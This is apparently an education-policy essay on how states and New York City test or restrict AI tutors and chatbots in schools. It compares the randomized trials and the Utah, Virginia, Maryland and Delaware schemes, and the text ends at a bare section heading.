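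The records of what students typed are more convincing than the grades. In a conference version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, Liu and colleagues classify about 74% of requests as asking for information, explanations or solutions. About 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. The assistant had a mode that guided students toward an answer, but only two instructors had it switched on at the end of the term. Without direction, adults at a selective university mostly ignored the tool or asked it for information and answers, which gives little support to the idea that students develop good habits with age.

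Universities have also produced the best results so far, in courses where someone planned how students would use AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (November 2026) compared classes whose instructors had designed their own AI activities with classes that had none, measuring learning mostly with supervised paper exams. Scores rose by 0.32 SD (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). In a trial at a Chilean university, Gallegos found that the gains came more from showing students how to study with a course chatbot than from getting them to use it. Students who received that guidance before the final scored 0.21 SD higher and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass.

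Together, these trials suggest that the teacher's plan matters more than the student's age. This strengthens the case for New York's pilots, since Brisk and Playlab let teachers design the activities. It offers less support for allowing AI only from ninth grade, because seventh-grade teachers can plan activities too.

### Preparation for work

Chancellor Samuels said at the September press conference that AI is part of the workforce older students "are about to enter". That is literally true for a senior in a career program. A student training for a technical certificate may need a particular AI tool next summer, and a school that withheld it would teach the trade badly.

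The argument is weaker for a ninth grader, who won't graduate until 2030. The knowledge needed to notice a wrong answer will stay useful longer than any skill with a 2026 product, and schools teach it in history and chemistry lessons that don't need AI. Kelly Clancy, the parent campaigner, told Gould there was "no way" the pilots would get students ready for the future and called them a "gift" to the technology industry.

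She is largely right about three of the five. Quill, Edia and Brisk are meant to improve reading, writing and math. A student who answers Edia's questions about a quadratic equation should learn about quadratic equations, but will learn almost nothing about using AI in an office. Only Playlab, where students look for bias in the software's output, and the Intel projects are about AI itself. City officials defend all five by saying they prepare students for future jobs, but that argument doesn't justify a writing tool that fails to improve writing.

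College is a better reason than work to start supervised AI use before graduation. The Maryland students had an assistant in their courses whether or not anyone had taught them to use it. If the Chilean result carries over, a short high school lesson on studying with AI could help college freshmen immediately. The lesson would also cost a high school far less than a software contract.

### Learning to judge the tool

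Most teenagers already have some experience with AI. In a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026, cited by Fortune (2026), 60% of teenagers said students at their school use chatbots to cheat. Many students already use AI without guidance, and supporters of the pilots want to give them some guided practice as well.

Students seem unable to tell from experience alone whether AI is helping them learn. In the Turkish trial, students who had used the plain chatbot did worse on the exam but didn't think they had learned any less. Students who had used the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it, but they had done about the same. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports that researchers in Sweden and Hong Kong studied 26,000 Chinese students and linked AI homework tools to exam scores 20% lower. The researchers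 suggested that students mistake effortless work for understanding. The study compared users with non-users, who may have differed in other ways, but this explanation is consistent with the Turkish results.

This supports guided use, since students who can't feel the harm won't correct it by themselves. It also suggests that the guidance should show students the harm. Seeing a practice score of 42 next to an exam score of 27 teaches a student something about chatbots that a slide on responsible use is unlikely to teach. Teachers could do this in any pilot by following the AI session with a short unassisted test and returning both scores. The city's published description of the modules lists topics but doesn't mention such an exercise.

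Opponents can reply that nobody has shown that students still use the judgment they learn in class when they are outside it. That is true of the trials discussed here, which measured math, English and course grades but not whether students had stopped copying at home. Guided use may make students wiser about AI or merely more used to it. Lessons in which students don't use AI themselves might work as well, if a teacher put a chatbot's flawed essay on the board and had the class critique it.

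### What a supervising teacher can see

New York requires a trained educator to directly supervise all use in the pilots. Supervision can catch some problems, such as a student going to another website or a tool producing something offensive.

Supervision did not catch the harm in Turkey. A teacher and another member of staff sat in on every AI session to make sure students used only the assigned program. They would have seen students finishing more problems than usual and getting more of them right. The harm showed up only afterward, when students worked without AI. Harm from cognitive offloading looks like success while it is happening, so supervision cannot replace a test taken without AI.

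Closer supervision is possible but labor-intensive. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) tested chat-based math tutoring with 165 students in five British secondary schools. An expert human tutor read every message the AI drafted and could rewrite it before the student saw it. Students tutored this way later solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for students whose tutors wrote all the messages themselves. The results call for some caution because Google helped run the trial of its own model, but there is little doubt that the method is safe when a professional approves each sentence. A New York teacher can't review every message while 30 students are typing at once.

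The gravest fears about teenagers concern their use of chatbots as companions or counselors, which may never come up in class. Fortune reported that Google and the companion chatbot company Character.AI face lawsuits alleging that their chatbots contributed to users' suicides. The American Psychological Association has issued a health advisory on AI and adolescents. A chatbot that a child treats as a counselor doesn't need the license that human counselors need to work with children. Martina Meijer, the New York teacher and activist, was referring to these dangers when she called teenagers "extremely vulnerable". In a statement to K-12 Dive, the AI Moratorium Coalition made the broader claim that the harms "affect students of all ages".

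Confiding in chatbots may be riskier for teenagers than for younger children, contrary to the usual assumption about age. A seven-year-old is worse at spotting a chatbot's mistakes, but a lonely 15-year-old has more to confide and more time alone with a phone. If so, there is little reason to think the danger ends in ninth grade.

The strength of this objection depends on the product. Students are unlikely to form an emotional attachment during twenty minutes of algebra coaching beside classmates, and the city bans companion chatbots in every grade. The objection is much stronger against giving each student an account with a general-purpose chatbot, which they could talk to about anything at any hour. Opponents might add that the pilots make confiding in a machine feel normal. That is possible, though most of these students encountered chatbots long before any pilot. A better objection is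 that classroom supervision can't reveal this kind of harm. If it happens, it will probably happen at home, on a different product, and won't appear in the pilot's records. The literacy modules could address emotional dependence directly, but their published topics, which include risks and overreliance, don't name it.

### Guinea pigs

Opponents' most common complaint is that the pilots turn students into test subjects. The coalition says the city is treating them as "guinea pigs and unpaid beta testers", with no clear way to opt in or out. Clancy used nearly the same phrase in Klein (2026), *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*. In its petition *Cancel the High School Pilots*, AIM for NYC argues that the city shouldn't require students to test AI for the benefit of billionaires. The city promises to notify families whose children are in a pilot class, which is not the same as asking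 their permission.

Part of this is clearly justified. Students in a test can be harmed, as some were in Turkey. Those given the plain chatbot scored higher on practice problems but lower on exams, both of which counted toward their grades, and they finished knowing less math than their schoolmates. A hospital would not enroll a patient in a trial on those terms without consent, and the vendor of a school product stands to profit from a good result in a way the students don't. The authority that runs such a test should decide who must approve it and what families should be able to refuse.

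But the complaint applies to more than tests. Opponents said the same in the spring about the draft guidance, which would have let teachers decide and included no pilots. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, called that plan reckless for "making children guinea pigs", according to Student Privacy Matters' *AI Moratorium Coalition Rejects DOE Inadequate AI Guidance*. She objected that the city was exposing children to AI without understanding its effects. That is a good objection to ordinary use, in which students bear the same risk as in a pilot and nobody records what happens to them. City officials said in September that they were removing or disabling AI in more than 38 programs that schools had been allowed to use. Students had in effect been testing those programs without an end date or a cap.

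The complaint therefore works best as an argument for a complete ban, which is what the coalition wants. Anyone who expects high schools to use AI eventually has to choose between having a small number of students test it knowingly and having students test it without anyone measuring the results. Erin Mote, who heads the education nonprofit InnovateEDU, told K-12 Dive that she saw the city's pause as a chance to build evidence of that kind. It is much less certain that these pilots can produce it, since the city plans only a "limited" evaluation.

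A small trial is also easier to stop. Maryland's provost commissioned one with 30 instructors before deciding about 40,000 students, so a disappointing result would disrupt few classes. New York's trial could include up to 50,000 teenagers, which is more students than most American districts enroll and about fifty times as many as Bastani and colleagues needed to detect a loss. By the end of the year, teachers will have rebuilt lessons around the tools, and the companies will have users to point to. The policy's one-year limit helps prevent the trial from continuing by default, but someone still has to review the results and be willing to end it.

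### Miami-Dade and Estonia

Miami-Dade County, Florida, gave high-school students Google's Gemini, which New York switched off. The rollout had reached more than 105,000 students by September 2026, according to Accelerate, over twice as many as New York allows in its five pilots combined. Accelerate cited the rollout as an example of school systems making such decisions when research on which tools improve learning "barely exists".

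Estonia has gone further. Its AI Leap program, a partnership between the government and private companies, set out in 2025 to bring AI applications to about 20,000 students in tenth and eleventh grade and to train about 3,000 teachers to use them in lessons. The name recalls Tiger Leap, the campaign that put computers and the internet into Estonian schools in the 1990s. Like Norway's policy for lower secondary schools, the plan addresses teachers' skills as well as students' access.

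Both rollouts are serious responses to the argument about work and college. They reach every student in the chosen grades and provide real practice, while New York's students get 15 minutes of Quill. If a school system is right about the benefits, its students will get them years earlier this way.

A state that gives every tenth grader an AI tool in the same term will have trouble finding out whether that was the right decision. It will have no similar group without the tool for comparison, and a change in scores could come from a new curriculum or from the chatbots students already had on their phones. Login counts wouldn't settle the question, because students' enthusiasm for a tool has little to do with how much they learn. Officials could still learn a good deal by varying how students use the tool, for instance by giving some schools a version that only offers hints. A trial in Turkey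 similarly gave classes two versions of a chatbot built on the same model, and only the plain version lowered exam scores.

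## What state control of testing would require

"State control" over testing AI in high schools can mean any of four powers. A legislature can write limits into law, such as the grades in which students may use a tool. An agency can approve tools before schools adopt them. A public body can run the test by choosing the schools, deciding what to measure and hiring someone to measure it. A legislature can also reserve the decision on expansion, so that no tool spreads to every school without a vote.

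A state can use one of these powers without using the others. New York's A.9190 would set a limit but require no testing. An agency that approves an AI tutor after checking only its privacy terms may never find out whether students learn from it.

New York City officials chose the five products in the city's pilots, set the weekly hours and will decide what happens when the year ends. With about 900,000 students, the school system is big enough to test tools by itself, but its decisions don't bind Yonkers or Buffalo. The same administration also picks and evaluates the products. A state government can bind every district and assign those two jobs to different people. Utah's legislature considered a detailed plan for doing so in March 2026.

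### Utah's sandbox bill

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try products for a limited time under special rules while an authority watches the results. State Senator John Johnson, a Republican, proposed one for Utah's schools in SB 322. He told lawmakers that students were already using AI and vendors were already selling it. Without a framework, he said, districts might adopt tools that nobody had checked, and harm to students might then push the legislature into "blunt prohibition". Officials might also adopt a tool statewide without asking the legislature. According to KSL's *Lawmaker* (2026), Johnson said the bill "requires proof" that AI works rather than asking legislators to trust that it does.

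The Senate-passed version of the Utah Legislature's *Educational Technology Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) would have created a five-year program ending in July 2031. Schools, teachers, parents and students could decline to take part. A pilot could last up to three years, or longer with a new approval.

Schools and districts would apply to the Office of Regulatory Relief, part of the governor's economic development office. The office would have 30 days to decide and would have to approve any pilot that met a list of criteria, including trained teachers, privacy protection and a way to measure outcomes. The State Board of Education could reject an application only if the pilot would break federal law. So an office that exists to clear legal obstacles for business would decide which pilots could start, and the education board would mostly act afterward, by suspending or ending pilots that broke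 the rules.

Before entry, the vendor would have to red-team its system, deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Testers would make requests a child might make, such as for help with self-harm, a way around the filters, or a finished assignment, and record how often the system refused. The vendor would repeat the tests every year and whenever it added a feature or a new age group. That rule would have covered a change like the one Google made to Classroom in August. The weakness is that vendors would test their own products, and the bill set no pass mark. The bill allowed the office to set minimum standards and hire outside experts to check the results, but didn't require it to do either.

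Johnson described parents' rights as "opt-in/opt-out", but the text provides only for opting out. Schools would have to notify parents in writing each year, and a parent could withdraw a child at any time without academic penalty. Children whose parents never read the notice would be in the pilot by default. Requiring consent would give families more control, but the pilot would then tend to include only children whose parents return forms.

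The bill's "human-in-the-loop" rule would require a licensed educator to review and approve any AI output before it affected a student's grades, placement or official record, and would let the student ask for an explanation and appeal. It would not require anyone to read what the software told the student during a lesson, so it is a much weaker safeguard than the British tutoring trial's approval of each message.

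### Proof, and who would judge it

After a pilot, the state board would have to ensure an independent evaluation. The evaluator would be chosen competitively and could not come from the vendor, the participating schools or the board. The evaluation would include tests before and after the pilot and report effect sizes, separate results for different groups of students, and the method's weaknesses.

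These requirements are demanding, with one exception. To isolate the effect of AI, the bill calls for "comparison groups or baseline data". Baseline data, meaning scores from before the pilot, can't isolate that effect by themselves, because most students know more algebra in June than in September whatever software they use. Another clause directs the board to compare the results with traditional teaching, which suggests a comparison group. But researchers have to form that group before the pilot begins, and the bill doesn't require applicants to have one or the board to hire an evaluator by then.

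The board would hold public hearings and, within a year of the pilot's end, send legislators a recommendation with findings on learning, safety, privacy, cost and several other criteria. Statewide use would then need a new statute. Legislators could overrule the board in either direction, but they would need supporting evidence to adopt a tool against its advice. Read literally, one clause forbids the board from recommending against a tool on the grounds that it failed the criteria. This is probably a drafting mistake, since the rest of the clause explains how the board should justify additional objections, but it is a serious one because the bill is meant to require proof.

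SB 322 would have allowed pilots below high school, even in first grade. It would have required each approval to name the grades involved and the vendor's safety tests to include cases suited to each grade. The bill is therefore an alternative to the two-part proposal rather than a model for its high school half. It would have protected younger children through conditions on each pilot, whereas New York's bill would exclude them by grade.

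The bill also let districts avoid the tests. Because the sandbox was voluntary, a district that disliked its conditions could have bought an AI product in the ordinary way and put it in all of its classrooms. The bill barred only statewide adoption without a vote. It did offer schools reasons to join the sandbox, including protection from some lawsuits and the chance of a waiver from state rules.

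### How the bill failed

The bill did not pass. The Senate approved it 24–0 on 3 March 2026, and the House Education Committee backed it 6–0 the next day with nine members absent, according to LegiScan's *Educational Technology Regulatory Sandbox* (2026). Citing "fiscal impact," the committee then sent it to the Rules Committee, which ranks bills that cost money (Utah House Education Committee, 2026). On 6 March the Senate filed it with the bills that had not passed.

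The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note 1st Sub. S.B. 322* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost the state $901,900 in the first year and $830,300 in the next, less than $2 a year for each public-school student in Utah. About two-thirds would go to the state board for training, technical assistance, reporting and similar work. The estimate doesn't list the independent evaluations separately, so a serious program might have cost more. The bill failed, although nobody voted against it in any recorded vote. Its failure shows that legislators would not readily pay for the program, but is poor evidence that they objected to testing AI in schools.

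### What Utah enacted

In the same session, the Utah Legislature passed HB 273, *Classroom Technology Amendments* (2026), which has been in force since 1 July 2026 and also uses the word "sandbox", but in a quite different sense. It allows high schools to offer an "AI sandbox course", in which students in grades 9 to 12 work with AI under supervision in a secure digital environment. The course must be part of career and technical education or take place on a campus with that focus. A parent must consent in writing, and no school may make the course compulsory.

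This looks much like the high-school half of the proposal, but the sandbox here is a protected place for students to practice. The law doesn't require anyone to measure whether they learn more than they would in another course, so a district could run the sandbox for ten years and be able to report only enrollment.

The rest of HB 273 limits the use of technology in schools. It required the state board to post a model technology policy by 1 December 2026, which districts must adopt, with or without changes, before July 2027. The model must ban nearly all classroom screen time from kindergarten through third grade. The law defines "screen-time" as using a device without instruction, guidance or interaction from a teacher, so a second-grade teacher could still lead an activity on tablets. The ban is therefore not necessarily stricter than New York City's rule for the youngest pupils. In grades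 4 to 6 of an elementary school, pupils may use school technology only under direct supervision and for a defined academic purpose.

The model policy must bar pupils of any age from using generative AI to complete academic work unless a teacher allows it for a specific purpose. Teachers may use only the student-facing tools their district has approved, and they may not let generative AI grade work by itself. The state therefore sets the terms and leaves the choice of product to each district. The law requires any instructional technology to be supported by "evidence, data, or demonstrated educational value" before a district lets schools use it. Because the list uses "or", a persuasive demonstration might be enough.

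### Virginia pays for pilots

Virginia comes closer to running tests. HB 1186 and its Senate companion, SB 394, created a pilot program for AI in elementary and secondary schools that expires in July 2030. Williams Mullen (2026), a law firm, puts the budget at $2 million. The state education department picks the districts, giving priority to those that serve diverse students, including students in poor and rural areas. Each December, the department sends a report to the chairs of two legislative committees.

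The Code of Virginia's *Artificial intelligence system use and safety in instructional settings* requires each district to write its own plan for evaluating the effects on learning, teachers' workload and equity. It doesn't require a comparison group, a common test or an outside evaluator. One district might report algebra scores while its neighbor reports hours saved by teachers, and the department would have to draw a statewide conclusion from both. The program's stated purpose, "funding, evaluating, and scaling" AI in schools, also presupposes that some uses will be worth scaling.

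Virginia does better on supervision, since state guidance must ensure that teachers can read transcripts of students' exchanges with any approved AI used in instruction, and that staff can monitor use through dashboards and automatic alerts. A teacher who reads a few transcripts after class can tell whether students asked for hints or just collected answers, which is hard to see from the front of a room. Oreopoulos and Low relied on the same kind of record to work out how Tennessee pupils had used Khanmigo.

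### Maryland drops certification

Maryland's SB 720, as Senator Katie Hester introduced it, would have given the state the power to approve AI tools. Morgan State University or another Maryland university would have helped the education department evaluate tools each year and certify that they met state guidelines. The Senate removed those provisions. The amended text, the Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Ready Schools Act* (2026), instead has the department publish a scoring rubric that districts must use when they choose tools. A university may help a district apply the rubric if the district asks.

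The governor signed the bill on 26 May, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Ready Schools Act* (2026). FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) still described it in June as supporting the certification of tools, but K-12 Dive reports that the law calls for a rubric. Under certification, one office would read a vendor's documents and every district could rely on the result, whereas with a rubric, 24 school systems may each read the same documents and reach different conclusions.

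Even certification would not have shown whether a tool works. The university would have checked tools against state guidelines, and a tool can meet privacy and accessibility rules without helping students learn.

### Delaware reviews the tools

Delaware has gone furthest in examining products. Its education secretary, Cindy Marten, described the education department's AI Assurance Lab to a US Senate subcommittee. Staff first study a vendor's documents on privacy, security, accessibility and intended use. Trained reviewers, including teachers, then give the tool prompts based on classroom situations. Some prompts leave out information the tool would need, and others are designed to break its safety limits. The reviewers score the answers against a common rubric and must support every score with written evidence. Vendors can respond before the lab publishes its findings. According to Education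 Week (2026), teachers also comment on whether products are safe for students.

The lab followed a statewide survey of AI use, and the results explain why officials wanted a lab. *Written Testimony of Delaware Education Secretary Cynthia “Cindy” Marten* reports that about 70% of the uses schools listed involved adults rather than students. Some school systems didn't know enough about whether or how AI tools processed student data. Schools also often used products differently from how vendors described them, so a review based only on the vendor's description could easily miss what happened in class.

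But the lab's reviewers are adults typing prompts, so they can't find out whether students know more after using a tutor. They can check within days, without exposing a child to the tool, whether it gives away answers or says something dangerous. The guarded tutor in the Turkish math trial might well have passed such a review, yet it didn't raise exam scores.

| Scheme | What the state controls | What districts decide |
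|---|---|---|
| Utah SB 322 (failed) | Entry to pilots, safety rules, evaluation, statewide adoption | Whether to take part, and with which tool |
| Utah HB 273 | A model policy with limits by grade, conditions on sandbox courses | Which AI tools to approve, whether to offer a course |
| Virginia HB 1186 | Choice of pilot districts, funding, guidance, yearly reports | How to use the tools and how to evaluate them |
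| Maryland SB 720 | Guidance and a compulsory rubric | Which tools to buy after applying the rubric |
| Delaware's lab | Reviews and published findings | Whether to act on the findings |

Only the bill that failed would have combined a test of learning with a separate decision about expansion.

### What a state can do that a district can't

Without earlier scores, a good test needs roughly 3,000 students to detect a gain of 0.1 standard deviations reliably, even if researchers can assign students individually. The average American district has fewer than 4,000 students across all grades. A state can combine districts, as SB 322 would have allowed through joint applications, and include rural schools that vendors would not choose to showcase their products.

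State control can also save districts work. *State K-12 AI Policy in 2026* (2026), from the education advocacy group ExcelinEd, argues that districts do most of the work of vetting AI tools and that most proposed laws don't require vendors to show evidence of accuracy or reliability. The group suggests that states supply common evaluation standards or central lists of approved tools. A district with one technology employee can't do what Delaware's reviewers do, and it makes little sense for every district in a state to repeat that work.

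State control can also give schools more bargaining power with vendors. Alabama has written a model contract clause that restricts what vendors may do with student data, which gives a small district more leverage than it would have alone. SB 322 would have gone further by requiring vendors to delete student data within 90 days of a pilot's end, accept the jurisdiction of Utah's courts, and cover the state's losses if they broke the rules. But some states are smaller customers than large cities. Delaware has about 140,000 public-school students, fewer than half as many as Los Angeles, and Los Angeles has not been able to stop Google from tying its search engine to its AI. A state's main advantage over a large city is that it can make terms compulsory for every school in the state.

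ExcelinEd also mentions Californian interest in contracts that tie a large share of a vendor's pay to students' results. These contracts would give vendors a strong reason to care about learning, but they depend on good measurement. A state that pays for any rise in scores between fall and spring will pay for progress that students would have made anyway.

The strongest argument for state control might be that districts would measure results the same way. Every public high school in a state already gives the same state tests, and students usually take them without a chatbot. If ten districts tried ten AI tutors and reported results on the same test against similar classrooms, a school board could compare the tutors, which it can't do when each district writes its own plan, as in Virginia.

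State control is less certain to make testing independent of vendors. A state can hire evaluators with no obligations to vendors, which few districts can afford, but states have interests of their own. Delaware's education department wants at least 75% of districts and charter schools to use AI tools by June 2028, and it also runs the lab that reviews those tools. In Utah, SB 322 would have had the state board connect approved vendors with interested districts, feature Utah companies at technology events, and publish case studies of successful pilots, while also evaluating those vendors' pilots. An outside evaluator would have reduced the conflict of interest, but the board would still have written the final recommendation.

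### What a state might do badly

AI products change faster than states can test them and act on the results. A three-year pilot started at a Utah school in August 2027 would have ended in June 2030, and the board's recommendation could have taken until June 2031. The legislature's next regular session would have been in early 2032, after the sandbox law had expired and the pilot's first ninth graders had graduated. By then the product would have gone through many versions. The bill required new safety tests after an update, but no new test of the product's effect on learning.

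A pilot can take less than three years. The trial in Sierra Leone took eight weeks, and a state could ask for results within one school year. But even modest tasks can take a long time. Maryland's districts had to have AI policies in place by September 2026, while Conduit Street's *Deadline for AI Policies in Local Schools Approaches in Maryland* (2026) found no sign that the group meant to study AI in the state's schools had met. The group's report isn't due until December 2027.

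Politics is another risk. A passage in SB 322 on teaching history warns against judging the past by "present-day ideological assumptions" and says AI tools should favor primary sources. That guidance has nothing to do with whether an AI math tutor works. The committee advising on applications would have had four business representatives but only a temporary seat for someone who knew about schools. In a state where parents oppose AI, by contrast, legislators might end a test before it produced results. City officials face the same pressures, as New York's cancelled AI high school showed, but a state's mistake affects more students.

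State agencies can also act without consulting anyone. In *AI must be governed wisely* (2026), a letter to the Cape Gazette, Delaware resident Michelle Parsons complained that the state had signed a statewide AI contract without legislative debate, district votes or a clear way to measure success. She credited the Assurance Lab for privacy and safety but argued that guardrails "manage risk, not results". Her criticism seems right, and Johnson's requirement of a legislative vote was meant to prevent the state from acting without such debate.

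The last objection is that schools differ too much for one set of rules. HB 273 exempts online schools and public schools in tribal nations where the district provides the internet service. Utah's analysts estimated that SB 322 would cost a district not yet using AI about $70,000 a year for a technology specialist. That would be a minor expense for a large suburban district, but a small rural one might not be able to pay it. Delaware's officials see the differences between districts as a problem in themselves. The Cape Gazette described the lab as a way to give all schools the same technology options, after use had varied greatly from district to district.

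A state can avoid much of this by requiring every district to measure results the same way. Districts could still choose different AI tools and teach with them differently, as long as they gave the same test and also reported results for similar students who didn't use the tools. Most schools would lose only the freedom to choose a measure that makes their results look good.

### Telling a test from a purchase

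Any school system can buy software for a few schools, survey teachers at the end of the school year and call it a pilot. The questions below help distinguish such a purchase from a controlled test. A parent or board member could ask them before the software arrives.

| Question | Utah SB 322 | Virginia's pilot program |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone set the measure of success in advance? | Partly. Applicants needed a way to measure outcomes, but no target | Partly. Each district writes its own plan |
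| Do similar students go without the tool? | Optional, because baseline data might be enough | Not required |
| Do students take tests before and after, without AI? | Tests before and after, with no rule on AI use | Not required |
| Is the evaluator independent of the vendor and the school? | Yes | Not required |
| Will anyone outside the program see the results? | Yes, at public hearings and in the legislature | Yes, in a yearly report to two committee chairs |
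| Does use stop on a set date unless someone renews it? | Yes, after three years at most | The program ends in 2030, but the law sets no limit for each pilot |
| Does someone other than the buyer decide on expansion? | Yes, the legislature, for statewide use | No separate decision required |

Comparing students who use AI with similar students who don't matters most, since test scores mean little on their own. A fixed end date for the trial matters nearly as much, because without one, schools will keep using the AI after a disappointing result unless somebody is willing to cancel the contract.

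By these standards, SB 322 described a real test with one serious gap. Changing "or" to "and" in the clause on comparison groups would have closed most of that gap. Virginia's program, as the law describes it, is a grant for adopting AI that comes with a duty to report. It could still become a test without new legislation, since the education department writes the program's guidelines and chooses the districts. The department could require a common exam and favor applicants who agree to introduce AI in half of their classrooms a year after the rest.

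## How classroom bans block controlled studies

Mayor Mamdani defends New York City's moratorium partly because he has seen no study, apart from company-sponsored research, in which AI benefited elementary or middle-school pupils. But the moratorium keeps researchers from running such a study in the city's classrooms. If officials wait for that evidence before lifting the moratorium, they could wait a very long time.

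In *Schools Went After Cellphones. Now It's Time to Ban Generative AI*, Friedler and Turner Lee (2025) make a similar argument for schools everywhere. They want schools to stop students from using generative AI for essays, homework help and coding projects "until we know how they impact student learning", and until children's privacy and well-being are adequately protected. They make an exception only for classes about AI. A class that examines a chatbot's answers may be worthwhile, but researchers won't learn from it whether an AI tutor helps a ten-year-old with fractions.

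A district with a ban can still get evidence from elsewhere, and some has already come from Tennessee. But it is in effect relying on other districts to let their pupils take part in trials. This works while only a few places have bans, but less well as more adopt them.

Allowing AI doesn't guarantee trials either. Nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, Stanford's reviewers found no strong studies of student-facing tools in American K-12 schools, so the bans take away an opportunity that schools had mostly ignored. In a memo to Mamdani's transition team, *Moratorium on Generative AI in NYC Public Schools*, New York campaigners argued that two years without AI would lead to better research by letting the school system set up rigorous ways of assessing it. Officials can write privacy rules and contracts during a pause, but they can't find out whether a reading tutor works unless children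 use it.

### Four studies under New York's rules

Neither the state bill nor the city's published policy has a research exemption, a clause that lets an approved study use an otherwise banned tool. The lack of one affects some studies more than others.

| Study | Would the bill allow it? | Does the city allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI tutor for K-8 pupils | Not in class, except perhaps for pupils with disabilities | No, apart from disability plans and "necessary tools" |
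| A live aid for teachers during lessons | Probably not | Yes, after a privacy review |
| Grading by AI | Yes, outside the classroom | No, in any grade |
| Lesson planning with AI | Yes | Yes, with approved tools |

Researchers could not repeat the Khanmigo trial in Brooklyn middle schools, because the city's moratorium rules out Khanmigo. The bill would rule out Khan Academy's exercises as well. It would also disrupt the comparison group. Oreopoulos and Low report that many control classes in Tennessee used other math software, most often an adaptive program called Waggle. The bill's definition of AI covers that software too; read literally, it covers any program that marks an answer right or wrong. If the bill passed, researchers in New York could compare AI only with paper, which isn't the choice most schools face.

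The bill still allows two kinds of trial. Researchers could test a tutor that gives explicit instruction to pupils with disabilities. They could also run a trial after school in the library, because the ban applies only "in classrooms". Robinson and colleagues ran one of their two trials of a reading platform at after-school sites. But pupils may be more tired after school than in class, and they miss sessions for different reasons, so a school board would still not know how pupils would do with the tool in an ordinary lesson.

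Under the city's policy, a team could test a live aid for teachers, but the bill would probably forbid it.

The grading trial reverses the pattern, because the city forbids AI grading, while under the bill a researcher could compare a chatbot's after-school grades with a teacher's. A researcher in the city might instead ask to have a chatbot score copies of essays, with the names removed, after teachers had returned the originals. That would show how closely the software agrees with teachers, but not whether faster grading gives pupils more chances to revise. Scoring the copies might still break the rule, since the city has not said whether an unused score counts as grading.

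Only the lesson-planning trial could go ahead under both sets of rules, at every grade level. New York could start one this school year.

### What trials with teachers have found

English researchers have already run a trial of this kind, reported in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024). They recruited 259 science teachers who taught Years 7 and 8, roughly ages 11 to 13, at 68 schools, and randomly assigned each school to one of two groups. For ten weeks, one group used ChatGPT and a short guide to prepare science lessons, while the researchers asked the other to prepare without any generative AI. In the second half of the trial, the ChatGPT group spent 56 minutes a week on preparation and the other group spent 81.5, a saving of about 25 minutes. Experts who reviewed a sample of the lesson materials, without knowing who had used ChatGPT, found no evidence of a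 difference in quality.

The software used in that trial is now outdated, but the teachers' behavior is still informative. They mostly used ChatGPT for one or two jobs, such as writing quiz questions, and used it less over the weeks. Many spent the time they saved on other planning. The researchers measured teachers' time and materials rather than what pupils learned, so the trial can't show whether the pupils were better off.

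A later trial in Turkey did measure effects on students, and the results were worse. For *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth studied 193 teachers and 2,816 students in grades 5 to 12 at a private school chain. They gave randomly chosen teachers a chatbot built on GPT-4o for planning lessons and writing materials. Students whose teachers had the chatbot found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Motivation fell by 0.11 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Average exam scores didn't change, but scores fell among students of the weaker teachers.

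Walker and colleagues report that students weren't told their teachers were using AI, so the students weren't simply reacting to that knowledge. Sungu suspects that weaker teachers handed out the chatbot's material unchanged, while stronger ones revised it first. The researchers didn't observe lessons, so this is a guess. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* adds that teachers in the control group could use other AI tools. The trial therefore compared a supplied chatbot with whatever teachers chose, and Sungu thinks it may understate the risk.

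New York City lets teachers in every grade plan lessons with AI, but a randomized trial has linked that kind of use to a small loss of motivation. The trial took place in one private school chain in another country, so it doesn't justify a ban on lesson planning with AI. It is a good reason to test the practice locally, which the city's rules already allow.

Tutor CoPilot is the best example of a live aid. It helps human tutors who teach math by text chat. When a pupil makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button to see three suggested replies, and may edit, replace or ignore them. Its designers recorded experienced teachers explaining how they would respond to mistakes, and used that reasoning to guide the AI. In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues randomly gave the tool to about half of 783 tutors, who together taught 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 in a large southern district.

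Pupils had to pass a short quiz, called an exit ticket, to move on to the next topic. They passed in 66% of sessions when the tutor had the aid and in 62% when the tutor didn't. Among pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%. Tutors with the aid asked pupils to explain their thinking more often and offered generic praise less often. The aid cost about $20 per tutor a year.

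Wang and colleagues had planned to use a standardized math test as their main outcome, but they couldn't because the tutoring service gave pupils whichever tutor was free when they logged in. The same child might have an AI-assisted tutor on Monday and an unassisted one on Wednesday, so the researchers had no fixed groups of pupils whose year-end scores they could compare. They roughly estimated that a full year with the aid might raise test scores by 0.024 SD, which is very little. Passing a quiz at the end of a session is an achievement, but it is closer to practice than to lasting knowledge.

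AI helped weaker tutors most in one trial but hurt the students of weaker teachers in another. The tools did different jobs. Tutor CoPilot suggested a sentence or two to an adult who already had a pupil's mistake on the screen, while the Turkish chatbot produced whole lectures and worksheets. Judging one sentence takes less skill than judging a worksheet. Walker and colleagues offer a similar explanation but caution that the two studies can't show which difference mattered.

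Their November review includes only 12 studies of tools for educators, up from eight in March. One of the four new studies is an eight-week trial with 874 American teachers, half of whom could get AI summaries of their pupils' assignment reports. Those teachers' pupils started and finished more assignments but didn't score significantly higher. The evidence on feedback is more encouraging. Software feedback on essays raised scores in a year-long Brazilian trial that predates ChatGPT and included about 19,000 students at 178 schools. Adding human graders didn't raise scores further. In German high schools, students revised their essays about equally well whether the feedback came from GPT-4 or from teachers.

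Under its moratorium, New York City could still test AI feedback on drafts if a teacher read the comments first, because the comments aren't grades and the teacher would decide which ones pupils saw. Stanford SCALE reports that the strongest results for AI tutoring came from tools that supported human tutors. If so, the moratorium allows the more promising kind of research. The state bill would block much of it by banning real-time aids.

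### Comparing districts

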